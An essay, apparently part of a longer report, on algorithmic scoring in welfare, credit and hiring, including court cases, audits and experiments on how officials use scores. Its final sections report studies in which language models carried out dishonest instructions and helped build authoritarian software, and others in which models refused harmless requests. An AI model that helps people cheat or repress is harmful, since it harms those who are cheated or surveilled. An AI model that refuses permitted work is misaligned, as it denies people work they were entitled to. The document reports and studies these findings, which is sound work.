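| Dutch childcare model | 2013–2020 | Press reports, parliament and the data protection authority |
| SyRI | 2014–2020 | The district court of The Hague |
| Rotterdam's model | 2017–2021 | The city, after criticism from its auditors |
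| Smart Check | About three months in 2023 | The city, after its own trial |
| French family benefits score | Since 2011 | Still in use |

Apart from Amsterdam's trial, the systems that ended had run for two to seven years. Courts stopped only SyRI outright. The authorities in Australia and Michigan gave way while people were suing them, and in the Netherlands journalists and a few members of parliament pursued the childcare affair until the government could no longer defend itself. Elections played a smaller part. A change of government led to Australia's Royal Commission, but Robodebt had ended more than two years earlier, and the Dutch prime minister who resigned over the childcare scandal won the next election two months later.

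The delay was hardest on people with little money, few papers and no lawyer. Most of the Australians who paid a false debt never went to a tribunal, and a refund several years later did not undo the harm of missing rent. Dutch parents who did appeal often lost, because the highest court agreed with the tax administration until 2019. Some people died before they were compensated.

Welfare scoring is a serious form of control, but over one area of life. The agencies wanted money back and did not care what claimants believed, unlike the authorities in Xinjiang. Claimants still cannot opt out, and losing the benefit can mean losing a home. SyRI and the French police requests come closest to the linkage between areas of life that totalitarian control would need. Judges, reporters and opposition politicians could attack these systems in public, which no one in Xinjiang can do. A democracy can therefore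 treat some of its poorest residents in an authoritarian way for years and still be able to stop.

These cases do not show that most welfare software is this bad. Systems that work tolerably well seldom lead to lawsuits or inquiries, so the court record over-represents disasters. It also misses some, because claimants who never learn that a score singled them out have no reason to sue. Several of these scandals came to light only because of one persistent lawyer or reporter. The cases come from rich democracies with independent courts, so they provide little evidence about welfare scoring elsewhere. Estimating the share of harmful systems would require a full list of systems, including those no one has complained about, and no government has published such a list with error rates.

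Audits have a different bias, because agencies that open their models to outsiders are probably more careful than average. Amsterdam got more bad publicity for a trial it stopped in time than many cities get for systems they never test. The French unemployment agency, France Travail, has been testing a tool that ranks job-seekers for checks. Clubic's *France Travail veut utiliser l’IA pour profiler des millions de demandeurs d’emploi* (2026) reported in July that the tool had run on 7,000 files and could eventually cover more than six million people.

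## Lawsuits, market data and audits on credit and hiring scores

A borrower rejected by one bank can try another, an option that a person refused state benefits doesn't have. Private scoring therefore seems to leave people an alternative only as long as other banks, landlords and insurers don't all buy the same score. If they do, one bad record can lead to refusals everywhere without any firm having planned it. This differs from the power Zuboff describes, which companies gain by steering people's behavior, because a lender or an employer only has to refuse an applicant.

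### What goes into a credit score

A credit score estimates how likely a borrower is to fall behind on payments. The best-known American one is the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850. Three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records from lenders, and a formula from the company FICO turns each bureau's file into a number. FICO publishes the rough weights:

| Part of the record | Weight | What counts |
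|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Late payments, debts in collection, bankruptcies |
| Amounts owed | 30% | How much of their credit limits borrowers use |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Age of the accounts |
| New credit | 10% | Recent applications and new accounts |
| Credit mix | 10% | Whether the borrower has handled cards, car loans and mortgages |

Income, savings and occupation do not count toward a US credit score, and US law forbids lenders to use race, sex, religion or marital status. Someone with large debts may have an excellent score if they pay on time, and someone who has always paid cash may have no score. Credit reports from China's central bank cover more, including official penalties.

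The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 lets credit bureaus sell reports only for certain purposes, including lending, insurance, renting and, with the person's written consent, hiring. Employers get a version of the report without the score. A firm that turns someone down because of a report must tell them and name the bureau, and the person can then ask for a free copy and dispute any errors. In a 2012 study of 1,001 volunteers, the Federal Trade Commission found that about one in five had an error that a bureau corrected after a dispute. About one in twenty had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for a loan.

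### How credit records spread to homes, insurance and work

Most American states let insurers use credit records to price car and home insurance, on the grounds that people with poor credit make more claims. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not allow this for car insurance. Landlords buy scores from tenant-screening companies, which combine credit records with rental and court records.

One of these companies, SafeRent, gave a low score to Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who wanted to rent a flat with a housing voucher. The company managing the building turned her down and told her that it did not accept appeals. She and other applicants sued SafeRent, arguing that the score counted debts unrelated to rent and ignored the voucher, which would have covered most of the monthly rent. SafeRent denied wrongdoing. In 2024 it settled for about $2.3 million and agreed that for five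 years it would not give landlords scores for voucher holders unless outside experts had approved the score.

Some firms look at much more than debts. Cerrina Feroni, in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Scoring Systems*, mentions New York life insurers, which may use information from social networks, and car insurers that install a box to record how customers drive. The driving data at least concerns the risk the customer is insuring against. It is harder to see why a person's social media posts should affect the price of life insurance, except that they have some predictive value.

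Economists have found conflicting evidence on whether bad credit also hurts people's job prospects. Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman (2018) studied Swedish pawnshop customers whose missed payments stayed on file for different lengths of time after a change in the rules. An extra year on file reduced their employment by 3 percentage points and their yearly earnings by about $1,000. Will Dobbie and colleagues (2020) used a similar difference in timing in the United States, where bankruptcies disappear from credit reports after seven or ten years, depending on the type. Once the bankruptcies disappeared, people's scores rose and they borrowed more, but their employment and earnings did not change. Part of the explanation may be that the Swedish borrowers were already on the margins of the labour market, where an extra obstacle does more harm.

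### Who gains from machine-learned credit scores

FICO publishes the categories behind its score, but lenders increasingly use machine learning to find patterns that a simpler formula misses. Such a model usually helps some borrowers and hurts others. For example, an old model might give 100 people the same 5% chance of default, while a better model gives 80 of them a 3% chance and the other 20 a 13% chance. The average is still 5%, but 80 people now get cheaper loans, and 20 pay more or are denied.

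Which groups end up among the 20 is disputed. Stefania Albanesi and Domonkos Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used American credit score with their own machine-learning model and found that the credit score misclassified many borrowers, particularly those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, poor and minority borrowers because it handled sparse or messy records better, and it also improved these groups' standing.

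Andreas Fuster and colleagues (2022) found less encouraging results in data on American mortgages. The new model was less likely to lower the estimated risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of white and Asian borrowers. The researchers then simulated a lending market in which every bank used the model. Slightly more people could borrow, but interest rate gaps widened both between and within ethnic groups.

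Marco Di Maggio and colleagues (2022) studied an online lender that used other data in addition to credit reports. A traditional model would have been 70% more likely to reject the same applicants. The applicants who gained most had low scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted. The lender supplied the data, so this may be an unusually favorable case.

Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson (2021) help explain why the results differ. They found that ordinary scores are less accurate for poor and minority Americans mainly because their files contain less information, not because the formula is badly fitted. A more sophisticated model can do little with a nearly empty file unless the lender adds new data. Adding data may widen access to credit, but it also means that more of a person's life affects whether she can borrow.

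### What European law allows

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, thought Europe's restriction on purely automated decisions did not apply to it because it only supplied scores and the banks made the decisions. After an unfavourable report from SCHUFA, a bank refused a loan to a person identified in court papers as OQ. SCHUFA then told OQ the score and described in general terms how such scores work, but kept the weights secret.

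In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the view of the credit bureau SCHUFA and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise only the bank would owe the applicant an explanation, and it could not give one because it does not know the bureau's formula. Such scoring is now lawful only if a contract makes it necessary, a law with proper safeguards permits it, or the person explicitly consents. In a separate ruling the same day, the court barred SCHUFA from keeping records of cleared insolvencies for three years when the public register deletes them after six months.

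The phrase "draws strongly" is the weak point, because a bank can say that the score is one factor among several, much as France's family benefits fund says its score only helps staff choose whom to check.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit too weak. In February 2025, judges ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough, but the firm could tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

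Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, point out that explaining a refusal helps keep forbidden grounds such as race out of decisions, lets people correct false data and tells them what they could improve. An explanation of how other data would have changed the result serves the last two purposes well. It is less useful for exposing discrimination, because one customer cannot see how the firm treated others.

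The EU's AI Act goes further and has banned "social scoring" since February 2025. The ban covers companies and public bodies that use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to where the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. The first condition is close to a legal definition of harmful linkage. For example, it would stop a landlord from turning away a tenant because of a rating of her video game habits.

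Ordinary credit scores fall outside the ban because a lender who uses repayment records to predict repayment stays within one setting. Genicot (2025), in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era*, explains that the ban was a response to China's social credit plans, and that the Act treats scoring for credit, social fraud or employees' productivity as high-risk but permitted. But Genicot argues that the ban's wording is flexible enough to be useful against other kinds of disproportionate scoring. The wording would have to be stretched considerably to stop landlords from using credit records, since a landlord can reasonably reply that old debts have some bearing on whether a tenant will pay rent.

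The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, data quality and human oversight, were due to apply to credit scoring and hiring software from August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 has moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a guide to the timetable, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

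### Mobley v. Workday

Workday, an American software company, faces a hiring lawsuit that raises much the same question as the SCHUFA case. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and some of its features compare applicants with the job. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using the platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. He sued Workday in 2023, arguing that its software was behind the rejections. If each employer had judged him by its own methods, he would have had to sue them one by one and prove discrimination each time. In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, allowed the case to go ahead because Workday might have acted as the employers' agent.

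Judge Lin's most recent ruling, in June 2026, also went largely against Workday. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that she refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as employment gaps. She also held that California's discrimination laws can protect applicants from other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The claims of Black applicants, women and people over 40 continue.

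Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its technology considers only qualifications. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company asked the court on 10 November to stop applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. It says that two companies built the three features the plaintiffs challenge, that the features were trained on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that any feature scored the great majority of those who joined.

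This is a strong reply to anyone who assumes that employers using the same vendor judge applicants the same way. Employers on one platform may use different settings, or not score anybody. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less convincing, because most job applications end that way. If a feature raised an employer's rejection rate from 90% to 95%, an applicant would hardly notice, though only half as many people would get through.

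According to court filings Sellers also cites, employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications using Workday's tools. That number shows how much hiring passes through the platform, but not how many of those applicants would have been accepted without the scoring. On 9 March 2027, Judge Lin will hear arguments on whether the groups may sue together.

### Audits with matched applications

Audits can test for discrimination without a plaintiff. Researchers usually send out pairs of applications that differ only in a name or some other sign of race or sex, then count the replies. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Language models are much easier to audit, because a researcher can put the applications straight into the model.

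| Audit | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and Marks (2025) | Gave several language models realistic hiring tasks, with company details and instructions to be selective | Interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female applicants |
| An and colleagues (2025) | Had five language models score about 361,000 invented résumés | Women scored higher and Black men lower than white men with similar records, which changed the chance of selection by 1 to 3 percentage points |
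| Wilson and Caliskan (2024) | Attached 120 names to more than 500 résumés and let three models match them to job descriptions | The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11% |

The audits reached different conclusions about who is at a disadvantage. They used different models and tasks, and Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that anti-bias instructions that worked in simple tests often failed once they added realistic detail. An employer therefore cannot rely on an audit of someone else's set-up. All three audits also tested general models available to anyone, not the products that employers buy, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

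Although a gap of 3 percentage points looks small beside many human prejudices, it could add up in a popular model. The model would be biased in the same direction at every employer that used it the same way, while different managers' biases may partly cancel out.

### When many employers use one tool

The general name for this situation is monoculture, in which many decision makers rely on the same system or data, so one rejection tends to be repeated everywhere. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that a single manager who interviews only applicants in purple shoelaces is being silly but wrongs nobody, since employers have no general duty to choose sensibly. If every employer in a sector adopts the shoelace rule through the same software, however, the people it rejects are shut out of a large part of life, and somebody owes them a justification. Equalising error rates between men and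 women or between races does not solve this, since the software can still be wrong about the same individuals again and again. Creel and Hellman therefore propose making the decisions less uniform, for instance by adding some randomness.

If five employers each wrongly reject 30% of able applicants and use independent tools, an able applicant who applies to all five has about a 0.24% chance (0.3⁵) of being rejected by every one. If the employers share one tool, the chance is 30%.

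| Tools in use | Able applicants refused everywhere | Out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent tools | 0.24% | 2 |
| Four employers share a tool, one uses another | 9% | 90 |
| All five share one tool | 30% | 300 |

The average applicant gets one and a half wrong rejections in all three rows. Sharing a tool does not add mistakes, but it concentrates them on the same people. One dissenting employer accepts 210 of the 300 whom the others reject. In Tirole's model, a platform reports an official's good work only in return for favours, whereas a hiring vendor could shut people out without wanting anything from them.

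Monoculture can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that each want to hire one person. Each can use its own recruiter or a more accurate ranking that a vendor sells to both. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked person left on its list. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which it is rational for both firms to buy the ranking, even though both would hire better people if neither did.

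A small example shows how this can happen. There are three applicants, one outstanding and two ordinary. A recruiter recognises the outstanding one half the time and otherwise ranks all three at random, so he ranks her first in 67% of cases. The vendor's software recognises her 65% of the time and otherwise ranks at random, so it ranks her first in 77%. If both firms use the software, one of them hires her in 88% of cases. If both use their own recruiters, one of them hires her in 92%, because the second recruiter assesses her independently if the first misses her. But neither firm will drop the software on its own, because a firm whose rival uses it hires her 44% of the time with the software and 42% with its recruiter.

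The loss in this example is small, and other models give employers little reason to worry. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a whole hiring market can lose in this way and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. But we can infer little about particular people from a limit on the total loss.

### Does monoculture really shut more people out?

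Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that critics exaggerate the harm to applicants because firms usually have a fixed number of jobs to fill. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without, whether the firms use one tool or ninety. If a firm's first choice takes a job elsewhere, it hires the next person on its list. On this view, the five-employer example is misleading because it implicitly adds jobs when the tools differ. Of 1,000 able applicants, 998 get at least one offer in the first row and only 700 in the last.

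They also find that whether a shared tool is more likely than a mixture of tools to exclude a whole ethnic group depends on the assumptions. If every available tool is extremely biased against some group, a single tool is sure to exclude one group. If no tool is extremely biased, a single tool never excludes a whole group, but a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. A shared tool also lets investigators find its bias in one place.

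The argument about a fixed number of jobs seems right for hiring across a whole market, but it applies poorly to credit because banks do not have a fixed number of loans to make. A bank that finds another reliable borrower can normally lend to her as well, so five banks with different scores may lend to more people than five banks with the same one. The five-employer arithmetic therefore fits five lenders better than five employers. Even in hiring, it matters to applicants who goes without a job. Hedden and Raghavan reply to the worry that the same people might go without every year by noting that decent software responds to new qualifications and experience. That is true, but such software may also respond badly to a long spell without work.

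In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and Creel (2023) want to ensure that no set of algorithms severely limits access to opportunity. This is a better target than the number of tools in use, and it directs attention to the points that nearly everyone has to pass through.

### How often one vendor's systems reject the same people

Until recently, nobody outside the industry could follow one applicant from employer to employer. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from the vendor pymetrics for 2018 to 2022, covering 3.4 million people, 4.2 million applications and 156 employers. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as planning and willingness to take risks. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. The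 model recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. Employers probably rejected most of the others without looking at them, since an average job drew 2,404 applications.

The models rejected about 42% of applications. If each rejection had been independent, roughly 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have been rejected for all four, but 10% were. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% were rejected for all ten, when chance alone would have produced almost none. One reason is that an applicant could play the games only once in 330 days, so every model in that period scored the same performance. Some employers also used an identical model.

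These figures are the best evidence so far that monoculture exists in practice, but they are less dramatic than they look. Only 522 people applied for exactly ten jobs, so 4% of them is about 21 people, and 84% of all applicants appear just once. Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of ability, so they could not tell whether the people rejected everywhere were good or poor candidates.

They also compared their results with those from the 83,000 invented applications that Kline and his colleagues had sent out, in which rejections were no more bunched than chance would predict. They suggest that centralised scoring may explain the difference. But Kline's team had deliberately made the invented applicants equally attractive. Real applicants vary, and separate human recruiters would also tend to agree about the weakest, so part of the bunching in the pymetrics data must come from differences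 between applicants.

Because software gives the same answer to the same input, the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They ran 939 applicants from a random sample through 495 models. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations, so none was shut out entirely. But to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, people would have had to apply for about 25 jobs similar to those they had chosen, compared with ten if the models had been independent.

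The same records show how an audit can miss discrimination. American regulators become concerned when a group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applications, a ratio of 0.90, which passes this test. But about 11% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black people. A 2021 New York City law requires bias audits of hiring software, but the city's official guidance appears to let a vendor combine data from all its customers, which could hide failures at individual positions.

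### Scores against human judgment

The best argument for scores is that the people they replace were not neutral. Kline and his colleagues found that companies contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than equally qualified applicants with white names. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. New employees then stayed about 15% longer, and the managers who overruled the test most often tended to make worse hires.

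Taking information away can also backfire. Some American states have banned employers from checking applicants' credit, largely to protect minorities. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson found that Black job-seekers became less likely to find work after the bans. This is probably because employers relied on other signals instead, which were less accurate for Black applicants.

Prejudice can also produce a monoculture without any software. If five managers each reject 80% of able applicants from a group they all dislike, 33% of that group will be refused by all five. The 0.24% in the first row of the five-employer table therefore makes human judgment look better than it is, because it assumes that employers' mistakes have nothing in common. A fair comparison would be between a shared tool and the managers it replaced, and by that measure a carefully built score will sometimes widen opportunity.

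This does not make every score an improvement. Prejudiced managers can be replaced one at a time, while a flawed model may reach hundreds of employers before anyone checks it. People can also question a manager. Louis had evidence that she would be a good tenant, but nobody at the building would consider it.

### How close private scoring comes to comprehensive control

Private scoring does come close in its reach. Credit records can affect where an American lives, what she pays for loans and car insurance, and sometimes whether she gets a job. These areas are also closely linked, since a debt in one can raise prices in the others. But each firm applies the record to its own business, and nobody instructs landlords to punish people who have had a dispute with a bank.

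How easily people can avoid these scores varies. Some landlords and small lenders check nothing, and few industries have only one hiring tool. People can appeal mainly over errors of fact. Someone whose file contains another person's debt can usually get it removed, but someone with an accurate file and an unfair score has few grounds for appeal, at least in the United States. The European rulings give that person somewhat more.

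Private scoring still differs most from totalitarian rule in its aim, because firms do not care what applicants believe. But if an authority could add political information to the records that thousands of firms already consult, it would have something close to Tirole's bundled score. Laws that limit what may enter a credit file therefore guard against political control as well as protecting consumers.

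### What lawsuits and audits miss

Lawsuits against companies often fail to reveal the most important numbers. In the Workday case, the company said the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data it had handed over did not record it. Settlements such as SafeRent's end the case before a court decides whether the score was unlawful.

When a bank refuses a loan, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so researchers can rarely see the false positives that would show a score to be unfair. A model trained on past loans also has little data on the kind of people whom banks have always turned down. Studies that find machine-learned scores more accurate have mostly shown this for people who had already obtained some credit.

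The largest gap in this evidence is that none of it follows a person across different kinds of decisions. Audits test one decision at a time and use invented applicants, so they cannot show how the decisions affect someone's life. The pymetrics records follow real people, but only through one vendor, and do not show whether those rejected by every employer they applied to found work elsewhere. If a woman lost a flat, paid more for car insurance and missed out on two jobs in one year, four sets of records would each show one ordinary event, and researchers could not tell whether a single late payment had caused them all.

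The Swedish study of pawnshop customers answered more of the question than most because its researchers could link credit files to employment and pay records. A full answer would require similar links to records of housing, insurance and job applications, across many firms and years. Someone would first have to build a database combining all these records, which would itself be a powerful means of controlling the people in it.

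## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to scores

A database that combined all of a woman's records would control her only if officials acted on its contents and she changed her behaviour because of it. Experiments can test both conditions by choosing at random who sees a score, so that a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the score. Researchers can't do this with real repression, so the evidence comes from child protection offices and job centres in democracies, online games played for a few cents, and surveys, some of them in China, where an honest answer can be risky.

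### Do officials follow the score?

Many critics fear automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that pointed the other way. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert.

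In the second experiment the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants accepted a low prediction more readily if the teacher belonged to a minority that people often stereotype negatively, whoever had made the prediction. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The pattern did not appear when they repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. They think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have known which answers would look bad in a survey.

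In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. They found that the officers followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition, and that adding an explanation did not make them trust a recommendation more. Officers like these will catch some of the system's mistakes, but they will also ignore it when it contradicts their prejudices.

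Participants in studies like these face no consequences for a wrong answer, so trials in working offices are more informative. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. The software used 460 facts to give each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. Even at the top score, that risk was only 35%. The county chose at random which teams could see the scores.

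In discussions of 207 reports, the researchers found only two cases in which workers changed their decision because of a high score. Workers noticed scores near either end of the scale and ignored those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on old records or missed the context. They rejected particular scores but accepted the idea of ranking families by risk, which is a weaker check on a bad system than refusing to use it.

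A trial of a similar tool in another Colorado county found much larger effects. Grimon and Mills (2025) report in *Better Together?* that workers consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions. Children whose scores were available to workers had 29% fewer hospital visits for injuries than children whose scores the software withheld, although the teams investigated no more families. With the tool, teams investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children, whereas without it they investigated Black children much more. Workers did not simply pick the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation.

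The evidence that judges defer to scores is weaker. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations of an American pretrial risk score 70% of the time. Judges would have agreed with many of those recommendations anyway, so the figure overstates how much they deferred to the score. Other studies in the review found that judges often overrode the algorithm, and in one of them a minority of judges made better decisions than it did.

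### What makes officials give way

Officials are more likely to defer if they cannot tell good advice from bad. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits answered 45 difficult questions about food aid rules. Those working alone got 49% right. The others also saw suggestions that looked like a chatbot's, and the researchers decided in advance how many would be wrong. On the easier questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. On the harder ones, caseworkers whose suggestions were all correct got only 65% right, compared with 22% for those working alone. Caseworkers therefore accepted bad advice on questions they could mostly answer alone and rejected good advice where they needed it. No client depended on the answers, and the caseworkers could not look anything up, so mistakes in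 real offices may be rarer.

Overwork can have a similar effect. *Routinized Deference* (2025) compares American child protection agencies before and after they adopted screening software. The number of investigations did not rise, but a much smaller share of them confirmed mistreatment. The paper's explanation is that overloaded staff stop analysing cases and follow the algorithm. This conflicts with the Douglas County transcripts, but staff there may have taken more care than usual, since the transcripts cover only a few dozen recorded meetings soon after the tool arrived. The paper, however, is not an experiment, and agencies that buy such software may have been changing in other ways.

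Officials also worry about blame. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, software predicted how long each newly unemployed person would take to find work, and 86 caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their clients. The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, found that the caseworkers instead put more effort into clients who already had good prospects.

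Arni and Körtner explain that a prediction gives supervisors something to measure caseworkers against. A caseworker whose client takes 200 days looks lazy if the software predicted 60, but nobody blames her if it predicted 300. This interpretation fits the data, but the experiment did not test it directly because it did not vary what supervisors could see. If it is right, a score about a citizen also helps supervisors monitor the official who handles her case, which would appeal to any ruler who distrusts his own administration.

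However, replacing managers with algorithms may make a state less competent. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases that analysts finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them.

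Nobody in these experiments risked punishment for disagreeing with a computer, while officials in Xinjiang had arrest targets to meet. The experiments therefore show what officials do when they are free to disagree, and a government that wants obedience can take away that freedom without changing the software.

### Handing dishonest work to a machine

An official who acts on a score may have moral objections as well as professional ones. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether machines make moral objections easier to get round. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. In some versions, a machine reported for them, and they chose how to instruct it.

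| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could get a dishonest result without spelling out the lie. The sums were small, with an honest player expecting 35 cents from ten rolls and a complete cheat getting 60. Köbis and colleagues note that behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive selling outside the laboratory. Setting the dial also resembles how governments give orders, since a minister who sets a savings target for fraud software never has to write down that honest claimants will lose money.

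The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. They paid another 975 people to act as the human agents and follow these instructions. The machines were four language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. A later experiment replaced the die with a tax return, on which participants could hide income, part of which would otherwise have gone to the Red Cross.

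Human agents carried out only 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat completely, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and about 60% in the tax game. Participants did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked people in the die game, and asked only slightly more in the tax game, so most of the difference in cheating came from how often the agents complied.

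Warnings to the models helped, especially when each user's instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. General reminders about fairness were less effective. An employer or a charity could use such bans, but they would not protect people from a government that writes the instructions itself.

### Would a machine ever refuse?

The argument that automation could keep dictators in power assumes that people sometimes refuse orders and that machines would not. Köbis and colleagues' results seem to support both assumptions. Suppose a ministry wants 1,000 welfare files falsified and gives ten each to 100 clerks. If 40% of the clerks obey, the ministry gets 400 false files and 60 clerks who know about the order and disapprove of it. A program that obeys 95% of the time would falsify 950 files, without any clerks who could tell a journalist about the order.

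The human agents in the experiment probably refused more readily than real clerks would, because they were strangers to the people instructing them and lost a small payment if they refused, whereas a clerk can lose her job or, in some countries, her freedom. In Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants gave what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level because a man in a laboratory coat told them to go on. Automation removes a restraint on rulers only to the extent that officials would have refused orders, which may not be very often under a harsh regime.

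Language models have also changed since then, and companies now train them to refuse some requests. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios, such as designing a surveillance system or targeting a company's critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

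The differences almost disappeared when Hall gave the models a routine programming task inside software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose, and all five did nearly everything he asked. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Other language models scored the responses, and Hall had not yet checked their scores against those of human raters, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be a scoring error. The models' compliance with routine tasks is the more worrying result, because people who build repressive systems mostly give programmers small technical tasks.

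Other tests from 2026 found similar gaps. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT and received substantive guidance for 33. Some of the requests could have come from an ordinary security firm, so not every answer was a failure. *AuAu* (2026) measured authoritarian tendencies in 17 models and found that a simple authoritarian system prompt (an operator's standing instruction to the model) greatly amplified them in all but two. A model's country of origin did not predict how authoritarian its answers were.

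Hall also gives the case against training models to refuse. A request to improve "citizen engagement scoring" might come from an ordinary city council or a secret police force, and the model usually cannot distinguish them. If models refused every request that sounded suspicious, they would be useless for most public administration, and private companies would be deciding what elected governments may do. This is a good objection for vague requests but a weaker one for Hall's programming tasks, where the purpose was written into the code.

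A cautious model's refusals can also favour the authorities and hurt the people affected by a bad rule. *Blind Refusal* (2026) asked models from seven families for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. They declined 75% of the time, even when the request was harmless and the model recognised what was wrong with the rule. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for political criticism such as pamphlets and limericks. According to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, the models were much more likely to criticise governments that permit criticism than those that restrict it.

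Company safeguards give little protection against a determined state, which can choose a more compliant model or download one whose weights are public and retrain it. The formulas behind most benefit and credit scores cannot refuse anything. Judging by the Colorado trials, a welfare office that replaces caseworkers with such a formula seldom loses anyone who would have refused on grounds of conscience, but it does lose people who might have noticed that a score was wrong.

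### What benefit claimants think

The people a system scores often see it differently from everyone else. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys with more than 3,200 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between a human official with a long wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision that was 5% to 30% more likely to reject people wrongly. Many were willing to accept slightly more errors for a shorter wait, but people receiving benefits were significantly less willing than the rest.

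People who did not receive benefits also overestimated how far claimants would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants understood the other group's views better. A government that consults the general public about welfare software will therefore hear mostly from people who do not receive benefits and who misjudge the views of those who do.

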